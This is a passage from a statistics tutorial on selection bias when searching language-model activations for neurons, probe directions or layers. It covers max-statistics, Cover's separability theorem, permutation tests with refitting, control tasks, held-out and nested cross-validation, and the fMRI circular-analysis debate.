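This maximum is Hotelling's T-squared. *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* gives its null distribution, which Hotelling first derived in 1931. With *n* prompts and *d* dimensions, (*n* − *d* − 1)/(*d*(*n* − 2)) × *T*² follows an F distribution with *d* and *n* − *d* − 1 degrees of freedom. This is exact if the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with the same covariance in both groups. Researchers already used the direction *S*⁻¹δ, known as the discriminant function, to assign individuals to groups. Hotelling complains that people often gave dubious arguments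 for the usual significance test of a fitted discriminant, which is correct only because it is equivalent to his.

With 200 prompts, 50 dimensions and no real effect, *T*² times 149/9,900, or 0.015, follows an F distribution with an average of about 1. *T*² therefore averages about 67, and the best direction has a *t* of about 8. By the formula for independent candidates, a researcher would have to search more than ten trillion neurons to get a *t* that high by chance. To be significant at 5%, the best direction needs a *t* of 9.8, whereas a direction chosen in advance needs 1.97.

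The table gives typical results for the best direction in pure noise, with accuracy measured on the same 200 prompts used to find the direction.

| Dimensions | Correlation with label | *t* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 3.2 | 59% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 8.1 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 14 | 84% |
| 150 | 0.87 | 25 | 96% |
| 199 or more | 1.00 | unlimited | 100% |

The squared correlation averages *d*/199, so the result in the third row is expected. With half as many dimensions as prompts, a fitted direction explains about half the variance of random labels on average.

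### Any labelling of 200 prompts

The last row of the table holds for every set of labels. A probe on 4,096 neurons has 4,096 weights. Requiring its output to be exactly +1 on the sarcastic prompts and −1 on the others gives 200 linear equations in those 4,096 unknowns. If the 200 activation vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. Some direction would then separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels were assigned at random.

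Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, counted the separable labellings when there are fewer dimensions than points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the result. C(*p*, *N*) is the number of labellings of *p* points in *N* dimensions that a flat surface through the origin can separate. The points must be in general position, meaning that any *N* or fewer of them are linearly independent.

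1. Add one point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the new set, because the separating surface leaves the new point on one side or the other.
2. If a separating surface can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so that labelling extends to two. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(*p*, *N* − 1) such labellings.
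3. Hence C(*p* + 1, *N*) = C(*p*, *N*) + C(*p*, *N* − 1). Starting from a single point, which has two separable labellings, this adds up to twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "*p* choose *i*" for *i* from 0 to *N* − 1.

For 200 prompts, the share of labellings that a probe with *N* weights can separate equals the probability of getting at most *N* − 1 heads in 199 tosses of a fair coin. The probe's constant term counts as one of the weights. The share is 2% at 85 weights, exactly one half at 100, 98% at 115, and 100% from 200 weights on. Cover states the general rule that a family of surfaces, flat or curved, with *d* degrees of freedom can typically separate 2*d* points.

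The 84% in the table is the accuracy of the direction with the best *t*-statistic, but other directions can do better. In 100 dimensions, a probe fitted only to classify the prompts correctly will often get all 200 right.

Real activations don't always meet the condition. If two prompts end in the same words and have identical activations but opposite labels, no probe can separate them. Apart from such duplicates, 200 prompts in a layer of 4,096 neurons are almost always separable, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence that the layer represents anything.

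### Directions that look interesting

A search can also mislead without any labels. Projection pursuit looks for the direction along which the data look least Gaussian, in the hope that clumps or long tails reveal structure. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) adds versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions. These results allow exceptions, and a search over all directions returns one of them. If it has two separate clumps, it will look like a discovery to a researcher who has plotted her prompts along a few arbitrary directions and seen only bell curves.

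Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied how unusual projections of pure Gaussian noise can look in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*. If the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of points, any distribution can be approximated by some projection. If the two grow in proportion, some non-Gaussian shapes remain possible. If the points greatly outnumber the dimensions, every projection is approximately Gaussian.

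The sarcasm search has about 20 dimensions per prompt. By the same linear equations as before, the researcher could choose nearly any arrangement of her 200 prompts along a line, provided it is not spread too widely, and find a direction that produces it from noise. Bickel and colleagues found that if the projection may involve only a few of the variables, all projections of noise are approximately Gaussian in the limit. A striking pattern along a direction made of five neurons is therefore harder to get by chance than the same pattern along a direction made of thousands.

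Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, study the search for the direction with the lowest kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and has a minimum of −2, reached when half the points sit at one value and half at another. They prove that for an even number of points *n*, if the data include at least *n* − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some noise direction reaches exactly −2. A researcher with 200 prompts and 199 noise dimensions can therefore find a direction that splits the prompts into two equal groups, each at a single value, and might mistake these for two kinds of prompt.

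Recovery gets worse even before that limit, because each added noise dimension gives the search more chances to find a low value. In their simulations, searching 32 dimensions instead of 2 raised the signal strength needed to recover the true direction by a factor of about two and a half. Testing the chosen direction on fresh data shows whether it is spurious but does not find the true one. They recommend searching a smaller space when theory supplies one. The usual substitute is the top principal components, but these can miss the signal if something irrelevant varies more.

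A p-value for the winning direction must come from the distribution of the maximum over all directions. *Significance levels in exploratory projection pursuit* (Sun, 1991) derives an approximate p-value for one measure of interestingness, and *The tube method for the moment index in projection pursuit* (Kuriki and Takemura) explains and extends the method. Each direction corresponds to a point on a curved surface in a high-dimensional sphere. The maximum is large if a random point falls close to this surface, so the probability of a large maximum depends on the volume of a tube around the surface.

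Kuriki and Takemura use an index that combines skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis. Along one fixed direction, the index exceeds 5.99 in 5% of large Gaussian samples. For its maximum over all directions in a plane, their formula gives a 5% threshold of about 10.0. The index along a fixed direction exceeds 10.0 with probability 0.0067, so searching the whole plane is equivalent to testing about seven independent directions. The number is small because a plane has only two dimensions.

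### Principal components and parallel analysis

The top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the variance along the first principal component, which is also the largest variance along any direction. In the noise example, every direction has a true variance of 1, but the top eigenvalue in a sample of 200 prompts is about (1 + √(4,096/200))², or 30.5.

The standard remedy is parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965. The researcher simulates independent data with the same variances as the real data and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average of the corresponding simulated eigenvalues (*Deterministic parallel analysis*, 2017). Later users often prefer the 95th percentile to the average. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes a version that needs no simulation. The researcher shuffles each column of the data table separately, recomputes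 the eigenvalues, and compares each real eigenvalue with the shuffled one of the same rank, starting with the largest and stopping at the first that fails.

This is the opposite of the earlier advice to use one shuffle for all neurons, which preserved the correlations between neurons while testing a null hypothesis about the labels. Here she is testing the correlations themselves, because a component with unusually high variance exists only if neurons vary together. Shuffling whole rows would only reorder the prompts and leave every eigenvalue unchanged.

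For the first component, parallel analysis is a permutation test on a maximum, but the comparisons for later components are less reliable. In simulations that *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites, the method was consistently accurate, and when it erred, it usually kept too many components. Strong signals cause the opposite error, which *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls shadowing. Suppose one strong component doubles every neuron's variance in the noise example. Shuffling the columns breaks up the component but leaves the doubled variances in place, so the null eigenvalues rise from about 30 to about 60. A second real component with an eigenvalue of 45 would then fail the test, although it is well above the noise. Removing each accepted component before testing the next one reduces the problem. Shadowing is likely in language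 models, since a few of their components often have far more variance than the rest.

Passing the test shows only that the neurons vary together more than independent neurons would, which is true of nearly any network. Testing whether the component is related to sarcasm requires labels.

### Refitting inside every shuffle

The rule that every shuffle must repeat the whole search also applies to fitted directions. For a difference-of-means direction, the researcher recomputes both group averages. For a probe, she repeats the whole fit, including the choice of ridge penalty, and the choice of layer if she reports the best one. Principal components do not depend on the labels, so she can compute them once and reuse them for every shuffle.

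If she scores only the direction she fitted to the real labels in the noise example on 999 shuffles, she reports a p-value of 0.001 for pure noise. This is the same mistake as comparing a winning neuron with its own shuffles. If she refits the direction on each shuffle, the shuffled separations are about 9.05, varying by about 0.10, and the real separation is unremarkable.

Random directions are also too easy to beat if she scores them on the data used for fitting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by fitting its directions to contrastive pairs and scoring them on a separate test set. It tests whether activations distinguish safety evaluations from ordinary use and reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than one of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance. Ten random directions per layer stayed near 0.5 in all six models,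 and the fitted ones reached 0.7 or more.

Random directions would average an AUROC of 0.5 in any case, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2 and both versions are equally likely to be drawn. The informative part of the control is the narrow spread of the random scores, which the study also reports. That spread still doesn't show how a direction fitted to shuffled labels would score.

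### Why the score should come from held-out prompts

A permutation test that refits the probe on each shuffle is valid for any score, including accuracy on the training prompts. But with 4,096 neurons and 200 prompts, a flexible probe gets 100% training accuracy on the real labels and on every shuffle. All the maxima tie, and the p-value is 1 even if the layer represents sarcasm perfectly. The researcher needs a score that can differ between real and shuffled labels, such as accuracy on prompts not used to fit the probe. In five-fold cross-validation, for instance, she scores each fifth of the prompts with a probe fitted to the other four fifths.

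The in-sample score is more informative for a difference-of-means direction. Suppose we add to the noise a real direction that separates the groups by three standard deviations, enough to classify 93% of prompts correctly if the direction were known. The fitted direction now separates the training prompts by about 9.5 standard deviations instead of 9.05. A permutation test would detect this increase because the shuffled values vary so little, but 9.5 is not a useful estimate of the effect size. The cross-validated accuracy would be about two-thirds, compared with one half by chance. It is far below 93% because most of the fitted direction is still noise, but it is a fair estimate of how well a direction fitted on 200 prompts classifies new ones.

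In-sample scores also rise with the number of dimensions in which a layer's activations vary, so a search across layers would tend to pick the layer where the probe can overfit most. Held-out scores on shuffled labels centre on chance in every layer. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a three-way probe trained on shuffled labels averaged 33.2% accuracy over 13 models, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With the real labels, accuracy ranged from 69% to 91%.

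The best layer's AUROC should be compared with the best layer's AUROC on shuffled labels, not with the shuffled average over all layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained probes for the correctness of medical answers on shuffled labels, with four models and four styles of writing. The shuffled AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, which the paper describes as near chance. The best layer in each of the 16 combinations averaged about 0.56, and the highest reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the finding holds, but the lowest real AUROC is about 0.09 above the highest shuffled one, compared with 0.22 above the all-layer average.

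The shuffling method also matters. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels in each fold. This is a valid restricted shuffle when there is a single split into training and test prompts. In cross-validation, however, each prompt has a random label when it is used to fit a probe and its real label when it is scored. No single relabelling corresponds to the round, so a p-value would be only approximate. It is simpler to shuffle all the labels once per round and rerun the whole cross-validation. The paper also compresses the activations to 64 random dimensions and refits. It correctly warns that this is not a chance baseline, because the compressed activations still carry information about the labels.

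### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from the model's activations or learns them itself. Their control task gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, with each tag about as common as in the real data, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. They trained the same kind of probe on these random tags and defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

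They used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, on newspaper text. Both accuracies come from held-out sentences.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was not meaningfully better at the real task, but it could memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

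Searching over layers by raw accuracy would also pick a different layer than searching by selectivity. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with any task whose answer depends mostly on the word.

A control task resembles one round of a permutation test with refitting, with labels assigned to words rather than to their individual occurrences. Because test sentences reuse words from the training sentences, control accuracy is far above chance even on held-out text. Shuffling tags among occurrences would have brought control accuracy close to chance and made almost any probe look impressive. But selectivity is a difference between two accuracies with no error rate attached, so it does not show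 how large a difference would arise by chance.

The method soon attracted objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but disputes the design. In natural language, a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, and argues that this measure does not require choosing the probe's settings by selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on the control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, contrary to the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out help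 from the model. If the model's activations identify the word, as they generally do, some of the control accuracy is due to the model rather than the probe.

By 2026 the term "control task" was used more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as random labels on inputs, without requiring that each word keep its label. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This interpretation is too strong, because an untrained network's activations can also support a selective probe, and with freely shuffled labels the control mostly measures overfitting.

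The better recent controls are designed around what the probe could exploit. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a control probe can score well by memorising words that appear in both training and test data. For its tasks on word sequences, it keeps every test sequence out of the training set, so memorising sequences doesn't help. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, where the correct label changes along each sequence. It swaps whole lists of labels between sequences and refits the probe ten times with the same capacity and training budget. The control probes did no better than guessing from sequence position, while nearly all the real probes were almost perfect.

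*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a model's internal states during step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching, which copies a state into another run, will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. The control probes were cross-fitted like the real ones but reused the penalty chosen for the real labels. A strict permutation test would choose the penalty again after each shuffle, but with gaps this wide that would probably not change the conclusion.

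Few of these controls use enough shuffles to support a small p-value. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests when probes can read word categories from a language model's weights, using 32 checkpoints from its training. It shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, and refits the probe each time. With 20 shuffles per category, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, so the paper treats the comparison as a check for confounds. Even if the weights did not encode a category at all, the probe trained on the real labels would be expected to beat all 20 shuffles at one or two of the 32 checkpoints by chance.

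## Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

A permutation test accounts for a search by repeating it on shuffled data. In held-out selection, a researcher instead searches on some of her prompts, records the top neuron, and measures only that neuron on prompts she didn't use in the search. The second measurement is an ordinary test of one neuron, so she doesn't have to correct it for the search. This method works even for searches that can't be repeated a thousand times, but it wastes data when there are few prompts, and it is easy to invalidate without noticing.

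### One neuron and one test

Suppose the researcher splits her 200 prompts into two halves, each with 50 sarcastic and 50 sincere prompts. She searches all 131,072 neurons on the first half, and the best one has a correlation of 0.44. With 100 prompts, chance alone typically produces a maximum that high across this many neurons. She then computes only that neuron's correlation on the second half. For a single neuron and 100 prompts, the 5% threshold is 0.197.

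The test is valid for the following reasons.

1. The first half alone determines the winner. Once she has searched it, the winner is a fixed neuron, as if a colleague had named it before the second half existed.
2. If that neuron has nothing to do with sarcasm, its correlation on the second half follows the null distribution for one neuron, because the two halves are independent. It exceeds 0.197 in either direction 5% of the time.
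3. This is true of every neuron the search could have picked, so the overall false positive rate is also 5%, however the search works.

The third step is the main reason to split the data. The researcher may have browsed plots, dropped neurons that looked odd, or asked a language model which ones seemed promising. She could hardly repeat all that on a thousand shuffled datasets, but a held-out test doesn't require it.

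The argument fails if the test prompts influence any choice, including the wording of the prompts or the token position. Fiedler (2011), commenting on brain research, points out that researchers select stimuli, task settings and variables as well as voxels. The test prompts must also be independent of the search prompts, and the researcher must fix the statistic and the threshold before looking at the test data.

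She should also report the result even if it is disappointing. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, considers a brain region chosen by anatomy alone, whose true correlation with some behaviour is 0.4. A study of 20 people that tests at p < 0.005 detects this correlation 13% of the time, and the correlations that reach significance average 0.69. If researchers publish only the held-out tests that succeed, the published correlations will be too high even though each study selected and tested on separate data.

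The maximum test shows which of the 131,072 neurons, if any, are more closely related to sarcasm than luck would explain, while the held-out test shows only whether the neuron she picked keeps its correlation on new prompts. If that neuron fails, the model may still contain a good one that came fifth in the search. The advantage of the held-out test is that she can deliberately choose prompts that differ from the search prompts, for example by searching on film reviews and testing on political commentary. Shuffling labels within one set of prompts doesn't test whether a neuron works on another kind of text.

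### How often each method finds a real neuron

Suppose one neuron is truly related to sarcasm and all the others are independent noise. The maximum test succeeds if that neuron's correlation across all 200 prompts exceeds 0.35. The split test succeeds if the neuron ranks first on one half of the prompts and its correlation on the other half exceeds 0.197. The table gives each test's chance of success for this search and for a search of 32 independent candidates, where the threshold for the maximum is 0.22.

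| True correlation | 131,072 candidates: maximum test | 131,072 candidates: split | 32 candidates: maximum test | 32 candidates: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | under 1% | 38% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 5% | 89% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 33% | over 99% | 96% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

Splitting the data loses most of its statistical power at the selection step. A neuron with a true correlation of 0.3 ranks first on 100 prompts only about 6% of the time, because the best noise neuron typically reaches 0.44. If it ranks first, it passes the test on the second part of the data 88% of the time. With 32 candidates, the best noise candidate typically reaches only 0.23, so the real one usually ranks first and the split loses much less power.

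Selection is harder than testing, so it helps to give it more data. If the researcher searches on 150 prompts and tests on 50, the chance of finding a neuron with a true correlation of 0.4 rises to about 61%, from 33% with an even split. Alternatively, she could keep the even split and test the 100 best neurons from the first half on the second, with a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests instead of 131,072, which raises the chance to about 62%. Both methods are more likely to find the neuron than an even split with one winner, but less likely than the maximum test.

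More prompts help both methods. If she searches on all 200 prompts and writes 200 more for the test, she finds a neuron with a true correlation of 0.3 about 40% of the time. A maximum test on all 400 prompts finds it 87% of the time. So the maximum test uses the same data better when she can rerun the whole search as a program on shuffled labels and only wants to know whether a neuron's correlation is real. Splitting the data is better when the search involves human judgement, and it also gives an estimate of the selected neuron's effect that the search hasn't inflated.

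### A layer chosen by its test score

The most common leak of test data happens when a researcher fits a probe to each of 32 layers on training prompts, scores all 32 on the same test prompts, and reports the best layer. She used the test prompts to choose the layer, so its accuracy is not a held-out result, even though no probe was trained on those prompts.

If none of the probes can do better than guessing, each accuracy on 100 test prompts has a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the best of 32 independent probes averages about 60%. An accuracy of 59% would be significant for a probe chosen in advance, so about three in four such searches will find a "significant" layer by chance. Probes on neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, as the shuffled-label probes for medical answers showed.

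A researcher can avoid reporting an inflated accuracy by dividing the prompts into three parts. She fits the probes on the training part, chooses the layer on the validation part, and scores only the chosen probe on the test part. She also uses the validation part to choose a steering strength, ridge penalty, or token position. Choosing the layer this way still inflates its validation accuracy, so she should report the test accuracy.

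### Neurons filtered before cross-validation

Cross-validation doesn't protect against a selection made beforehand on the same data. Suppose the researcher wants a probe that uses only a few neurons. She keeps the 100 neurons with the strongest correlations over all 200 prompts, then runs five-fold cross-validation on a probe that sums their activations, taking each neuron's sign from the training folds.

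If all the neurons are independent noise, the 100 she keeps will have correlations of about 0.25 with the labels, and together they will give a cross-validated accuracy of about 99%. The probe never trains on the prompts in the test fold, but she chose the neurons using the labels of all the prompts, including those. If she reselected the neurons using only the training folds each time, accuracy would fall to about 50%.

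Geneticists had this problem two decades ago. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) reanalysed two well-known datasets. One had measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. The other had measurements of 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two kinds of leukaemia. Researchers had published claims that two or three genes were enough to classify the samples almost without error.

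They first reproduced this kind of result. They added genes one at a time to a linear classifier, choosing each by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the classifier predicts each sample after fitting to all the others. With three genes, the error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. They then ran a ten-fold cross-validation that repeated the gene selection within every fold. The error was about 15% on the colon data once the classifier had more than seven genes, and about 5% on the leukaemia data.

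A second experiment used a support vector machine, another linear classifier, and instead started with all the genes and discarded those with the smallest weights. The colon samples were split 50 times into 31 for selection and training and 31 for testing. The lowest average test error was 17.5%, with 26 genes.

Finally, they shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times and selected genes for each shuffled set. When they selected the genes before the leave-one-out cross-validation, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection in each fold, the error was between 40% and 45%. Guessing in proportion to the class sizes would give 46%, so the corrected procedure did little better than chance, as it should with shuffled labels.

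Their own analysis had a small leak too. To save computing time in the first experiment, they began by using all the samples to narrow the genes to 400. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias but ignore it, so their corrected errors for that experiment are, if anything, slightly too low.

### Nested cross-validation

A researcher with too few prompts to set aside a test set can use nested cross-validation, which uses every prompt for both choosing and testing, but never for both in the same round. In the sarcasm search, suppose she wants the best probe among 160 settings, one for each combination of 32 layers and five ridge penalties.

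1. She divides the 200 prompts into five outer folds of 40 and sets the first fold aside.
2. She divides the other 160 prompts into five inner folds of 32. For each setting, she fits the probe on four inner folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each inner fold has had its turn.
3. She picks the setting with the best average inner score and refits the probe with that setting on all 160 prompts.
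4. She scores this one probe on the 40 prompts she set aside.
5. She repeats steps 1 to 4 for the other four outer folds and averages the five outer scores.

This takes 4,005 fits. If she also filters neurons, she must redo the filter within every inner training set and again for the refit in step 3. The best inner score is inflated because she picked it as the best of 160. The prompts in the outer fold had no influence on that choice, so the outer score isn't inflated.

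The average outer score measures the performance of the whole procedure, not of one particular layer. The five rounds may choose layers 14, 15, 15, 17 and 14, so the average isn't the score of any single probe. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that each fold will generally select a set of genes that has few in common with the original set. This variation doesn't matter for a claim that sarcasm can be read from the activations, but a claim about layer 15 requires a separate test set.

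The five outer scores are not independent either, since any two outer training sets share 120 of their 160 prompts, so she can't treat them as five separate experiments to get a p-value. She can instead shuffle the labels and rerun the whole nested procedure, refitting each time, but 999 shuffles would need about four million fits. A single held-out test set needs far less compute, if she can write more prompts.

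### Templates on both sides of the split

A random split doesn't make the two parts independent if they contain related prompts. With the ten templates from before, five of each kind, the best noise neuron can have a correlation of about 0.97 with the labels. A random split puts fillings of every template in both halves, so the neuron's correlation on the held-out half will be just as high. The researcher will wrongly conclude that she has confirmed the correlation on fresh data.

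She has to split by template, for example by searching on three templates of each kind and testing on the other two of each. But there are only six ways to label two of the four test templates as sarcastic, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/6. As with shuffling, adding fillings doesn't lower this minimum, so to reach 0.05 she needs at least six test templates, three of each kind.

The same goes for tokens from one text, different questions about one document, and sentences on one topic. If the sarcastic prompts are mostly about weather and the sincere ones mostly about cooking, testing on held-out topics that have both sarcastic and sincere prompts will show whether the neuron tracks sarcasm or the weather.

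### The argument over circular analysis in brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers call an analysis circular if it is based on data selected for showing the effect of interest or a related one. This definition comes from *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), whose authors had taken different sides in a dispute that began the year before.

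*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) helped draw attention to the bias that can arise when the same data are used for selecting and for measuring. It reviewed all 134 fMRI studies published in 2008 in five leading journals and found that 57 contained at least one analysis that could be biased in this way. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The paper doesn't conclude that the main claims of these studies were wrong, because a claim may not depend on the biased analysis and the bias may be small.

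Selecting voxels with data that includes the test set can greatly inflate a classifier's accuracy. In one demonstration, researchers analysed scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions (p < 0.001), then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the category of the object and the person's task with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers.

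Selecting the voxels using independent data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular results could not have shown that only the category finding would hold up.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed out that some published correlations between brain activity and personality scores were above 0.8, which is higher than the reliability of the measurements should allow. With a reliability of about 0.8 for the questionnaires and 0.7 for the scans, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce an observed correlation of only about 0.74.

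Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 correlations between brain activity and personality scores, and emailed the researchers to ask how they had computed them. They received replies about 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those same voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues ran this procedure on noise, with 10 simulated people and 10,000 voxels, and got very high correlations and convincing scatterplots. They recommended choosing the voxels on half of the scanning runs and measuring the correlation on the other half.

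Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that these studies had run a single valid test over the whole brain, corrected for the number of voxels. They argued that the correlations only described what that test had found and were not a second inference from the same data. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, treated the problem as ordinary selection bias, neither new nor specific to fMRI. Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed most of the inflation to small samples and strict thresholds.

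In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, Vul and colleagues note that no commentator disputed that the correlations were inflated. They accept that a properly corrected whole-brain test is a sound way to detect a correlation. The two sides still disagreed about whether anyone had read the correlations as measures of strength, and the evidence favours Vul and colleagues. They cite a 2005 paper, co-authored by Lieberman, that used such a correlation to say that brain activity explained 74% of the variance in a behavioural measure, against 16% for a questionnaire. They also knew of one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56.

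A researcher studying language models can use a corrected test on all the data to establish that an effect exists, but she needs held-out data, or some other correction, before she says how strong it is.

Splitting by scanning run leaves the same people in both halves, a weakness that Vul and colleagues partly concede. If, in a sample of 10 people, those with a high response in some voxel happen to be the anxious ones, the correlation will probably appear again in the second half. Vul and colleagues say that splitting by person may be necessary. The people correspond to the templates in the sarcasm prompts.

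### Using one test set many times

A test set is good for only one test. If a researcher scores a probe, dislikes the result, changes something and scores again on the same prompts, she is searching on the test set. The harm depends on the size of the set and how she uses the scores.

Suppose a researcher scores 100 useless probes on the same 100 test prompts. If she reports the best one, its accuracy will be about 62%, and a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests will account for the selection. But if she reverses every probe that scored below 50% and lets all 100 vote on each prompt, the vote will be right on about 79% of the test prompts and still be at chance on new ones. The correction for 100 tests doesn't cover this, because the final classifier depends on all the scores, and she would have to count every classifier that other scores could have led to. With 10,000 test prompts, the best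 probe would score about 51% and the vote about 53%.

Repeatedly adjusting a method according to its test score is a milder form of choosing on the test data. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to make repeated use safe. The researcher never sees the held-out data directly, but asks a program for a score. The program compares the scores on the training data and the held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and it does this only a limited number of times. With 100 prompts, a single accuracy has a standard error of five points even before noise is added, so a researcher with a small test set would do better to write new prompts.

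In practice, reusing test data often does less damage than one might fear. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants submit predictions many times. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data, and a private part decides the final ranking. The paper compared scores on the two parts and found little sign of substantial overfitting in most competitions. This is good evidence that ordinary repeated use is much less harmful than the voting trick. It is less reassuring for someone with a few hundred prompts, because the error from reuse is larger when the test set is smaller.

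### What interpretability studies do

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding the parts of a language model that carry out a task. Some methods look for circuits, and others look for the features in a layer that hold an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Each task has a training set for finding the parts, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick checks, and a private test set that users never see. Much as in a Kaggle competition, users upload a circuit, or the location of their features and the method for extracting them, and a server scores the submission.

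This enforces held-out selection, since entrants must commit to a location before the private data are used. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Its private test set contains names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test sets, so a method can't succeed by finding features for particular names. This removes one form of the template leak, and a further test would use different sentence patterns. However, people can still submit many times, and the top result on a leaderboard is itself the best of many.

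The benchmark's own baselines include a search over layers. For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues build features from the training data for each layer and a few token positions, keep the highest-scoring position in each layer, and report both the best layer's score and the average over layers. The gap between two methods can be much wider on one measure than on the other. For the carried 1 in Google's Gemma-2 model, features from sparse autoencoders scored 46% in the best layer, and features from distributed alignment search, a supervised method, scored 37%. Averaged over layers, the scores were 32% and 31%.

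Choosing a layer doesn't inflate the average, but the average penalises a method that works well in only a few layers. The best score is more interesting, but it is fair only if the position and layer were chosen on one set of data and scored on another. With 1,000 test examples, picking the best of 26 layers adds at most about three points by luck, which can't explain a nine-point gap. But one of the multiple-choice tasks has only 260 questions across all its splits, and on a test set of 50, picking the best layer could add more than ten points.

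Other recent studies separate choosing from testing. De Varda and colleagues matched the axes of two models on some sentences and measured the match on the rest, and *How Far Can You Steer?* fixed its steering settings before measuring their effects on held-out data. Those effects need no correction for the choice of setting. A weaker practice is to fit probes on training data and then report the layer with the highest test score. The reported accuracy is then held-out for the probe's weights but not for the choice of layer. If a paper doesn't say which data were used to choose the layer, a reader should treat the figure as the best score across all the model's layers.

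## What can be said about the winner's size and location

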